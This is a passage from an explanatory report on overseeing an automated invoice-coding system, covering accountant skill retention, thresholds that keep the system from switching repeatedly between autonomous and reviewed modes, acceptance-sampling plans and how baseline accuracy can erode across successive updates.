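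All of these doctors were still performing colonoscopies. An accountant whose company has automated invoice coding may go months without coding an invoice and so could lose more skill, although coding from a manual may also be easier to relearn than spotting growths on a moving image. The blind audit provides some practice, since its double coding gives the company about 412 codings a month to share among its staff, including everyone who would have to take over.

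The company should also use these audits to measure the accountants' accuracy, because the cost-based floor depends on it. If the error rate in reviewed invoices is 3% instead of 1%, the floor drops from 95% to 93%. The company would then be right to keep a less accurate system in place, but only because its accountants had become worse at checking invoices.

### Switching back and forth

A system whose accuracy is close to the floor can move repeatedly between placements by chance. Suppose the company demotes the system after any month with at least 11 errors in the audit of 200, and reinstates it after any month with fewer. If the system's accuracy stays at 95%, 42% of months will have at least 11 errors, so it would change placement about six times a year. These changes would disrupt the accountants' work even though the system's accuracy had stayed the same.

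The remedy is to require stronger evidence for reinstatement than for keeping autonomy. AWS promotes an agent into a tier only once its score reaches five points above the tier's lower limit, but doesn't demote it until the score falls to that limit. The invoice company's requalification test has the same effect, since a system with 95% accuracy would fail it more than 95% of the time.

Dodge's original plan for factory inspection returned to full checking after a single error, which Hryniewicz considers its weakest point. In 1951, Dodge and Torrey revised the plan so that inspectors continued sampling after an error and returned to full checking only if they found another within the next k sampled items. With k = 100 and the same settings as before, the invoice company would switch about ten times a month instead of 15 and check 36% of invoices instead of 53%, but the error rate after corrections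 would rise from 1.4% to 1.9%.

That version reacts more slowly to a sudden decline, so Dodge and Torrey added a rule to check the next four items after any error. A later plan adds a step between sampling and full checking. Inspectors check a larger fraction after a certain number of errors, and check everything only after a second, higher number. The invoice company's larger audit after a warning has the same purpose.

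### Updates that lower the baseline

Every update to the system needs a new test. If the company makes the latest result the new baseline each time, its two-point tolerance applies only to the difference between one version and the next.

| Version | Accuracy | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | – | – |
| First update | 96% | 1 point | 1 point |
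| Second update | 95% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third update | 94% | 1 point | 3 points |

Each update passes when the company compares it with the previous version, even though the system has lost three points in total. A fixed floor of 95% would stop the third update, but a floor defined as two points below the current baseline would not, because it would have fallen along with the baseline.

Significance tests don't prevent this. Suppose an update turns 20 of the 2,000 stored invoices from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by half a point, and McNemar's test gives z = (20 − 10) ÷ √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Six such updates would lower accuracy from 97% to 94% without a single significant result. If the company instead compared the sixth update with the original, it might find that 90 invoices had gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong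 to right, which would give a z of about 5.5.

The company should compare each update with the previous version, which helps engineers find a faulty change, and with the original, which shows how much accuracy the system has lost since the company granted it autonomy. If an update makes the system more accurate, the company can run a fresh test and then raise the baseline, so that it notices a later fall in accuracy sooner.

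Lowering the baseline is sometimes correct, depending on why accuracy appears to have declined. *The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes three causes. If the expert has changed the methods that the system follows, the system needs new examples. If the system has become worse, the organisation should restore an earlier version and review more of the system's work. If the standard for judging answers has changed, the organisation should revise the standard and recalculate the old results under it.

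For the invoice company, the last case would arise if a new coding manual required more detailed codes. Accountants would mark the original system's stored answers again under the new manual. If those answers now scored 96%, the baseline would become 96%, because only the standard had changed. Lowering the baseline for any other reason means granting autonomy again at a lower accuracy, so the finance director should first ask for the same evidence that the original approval required.
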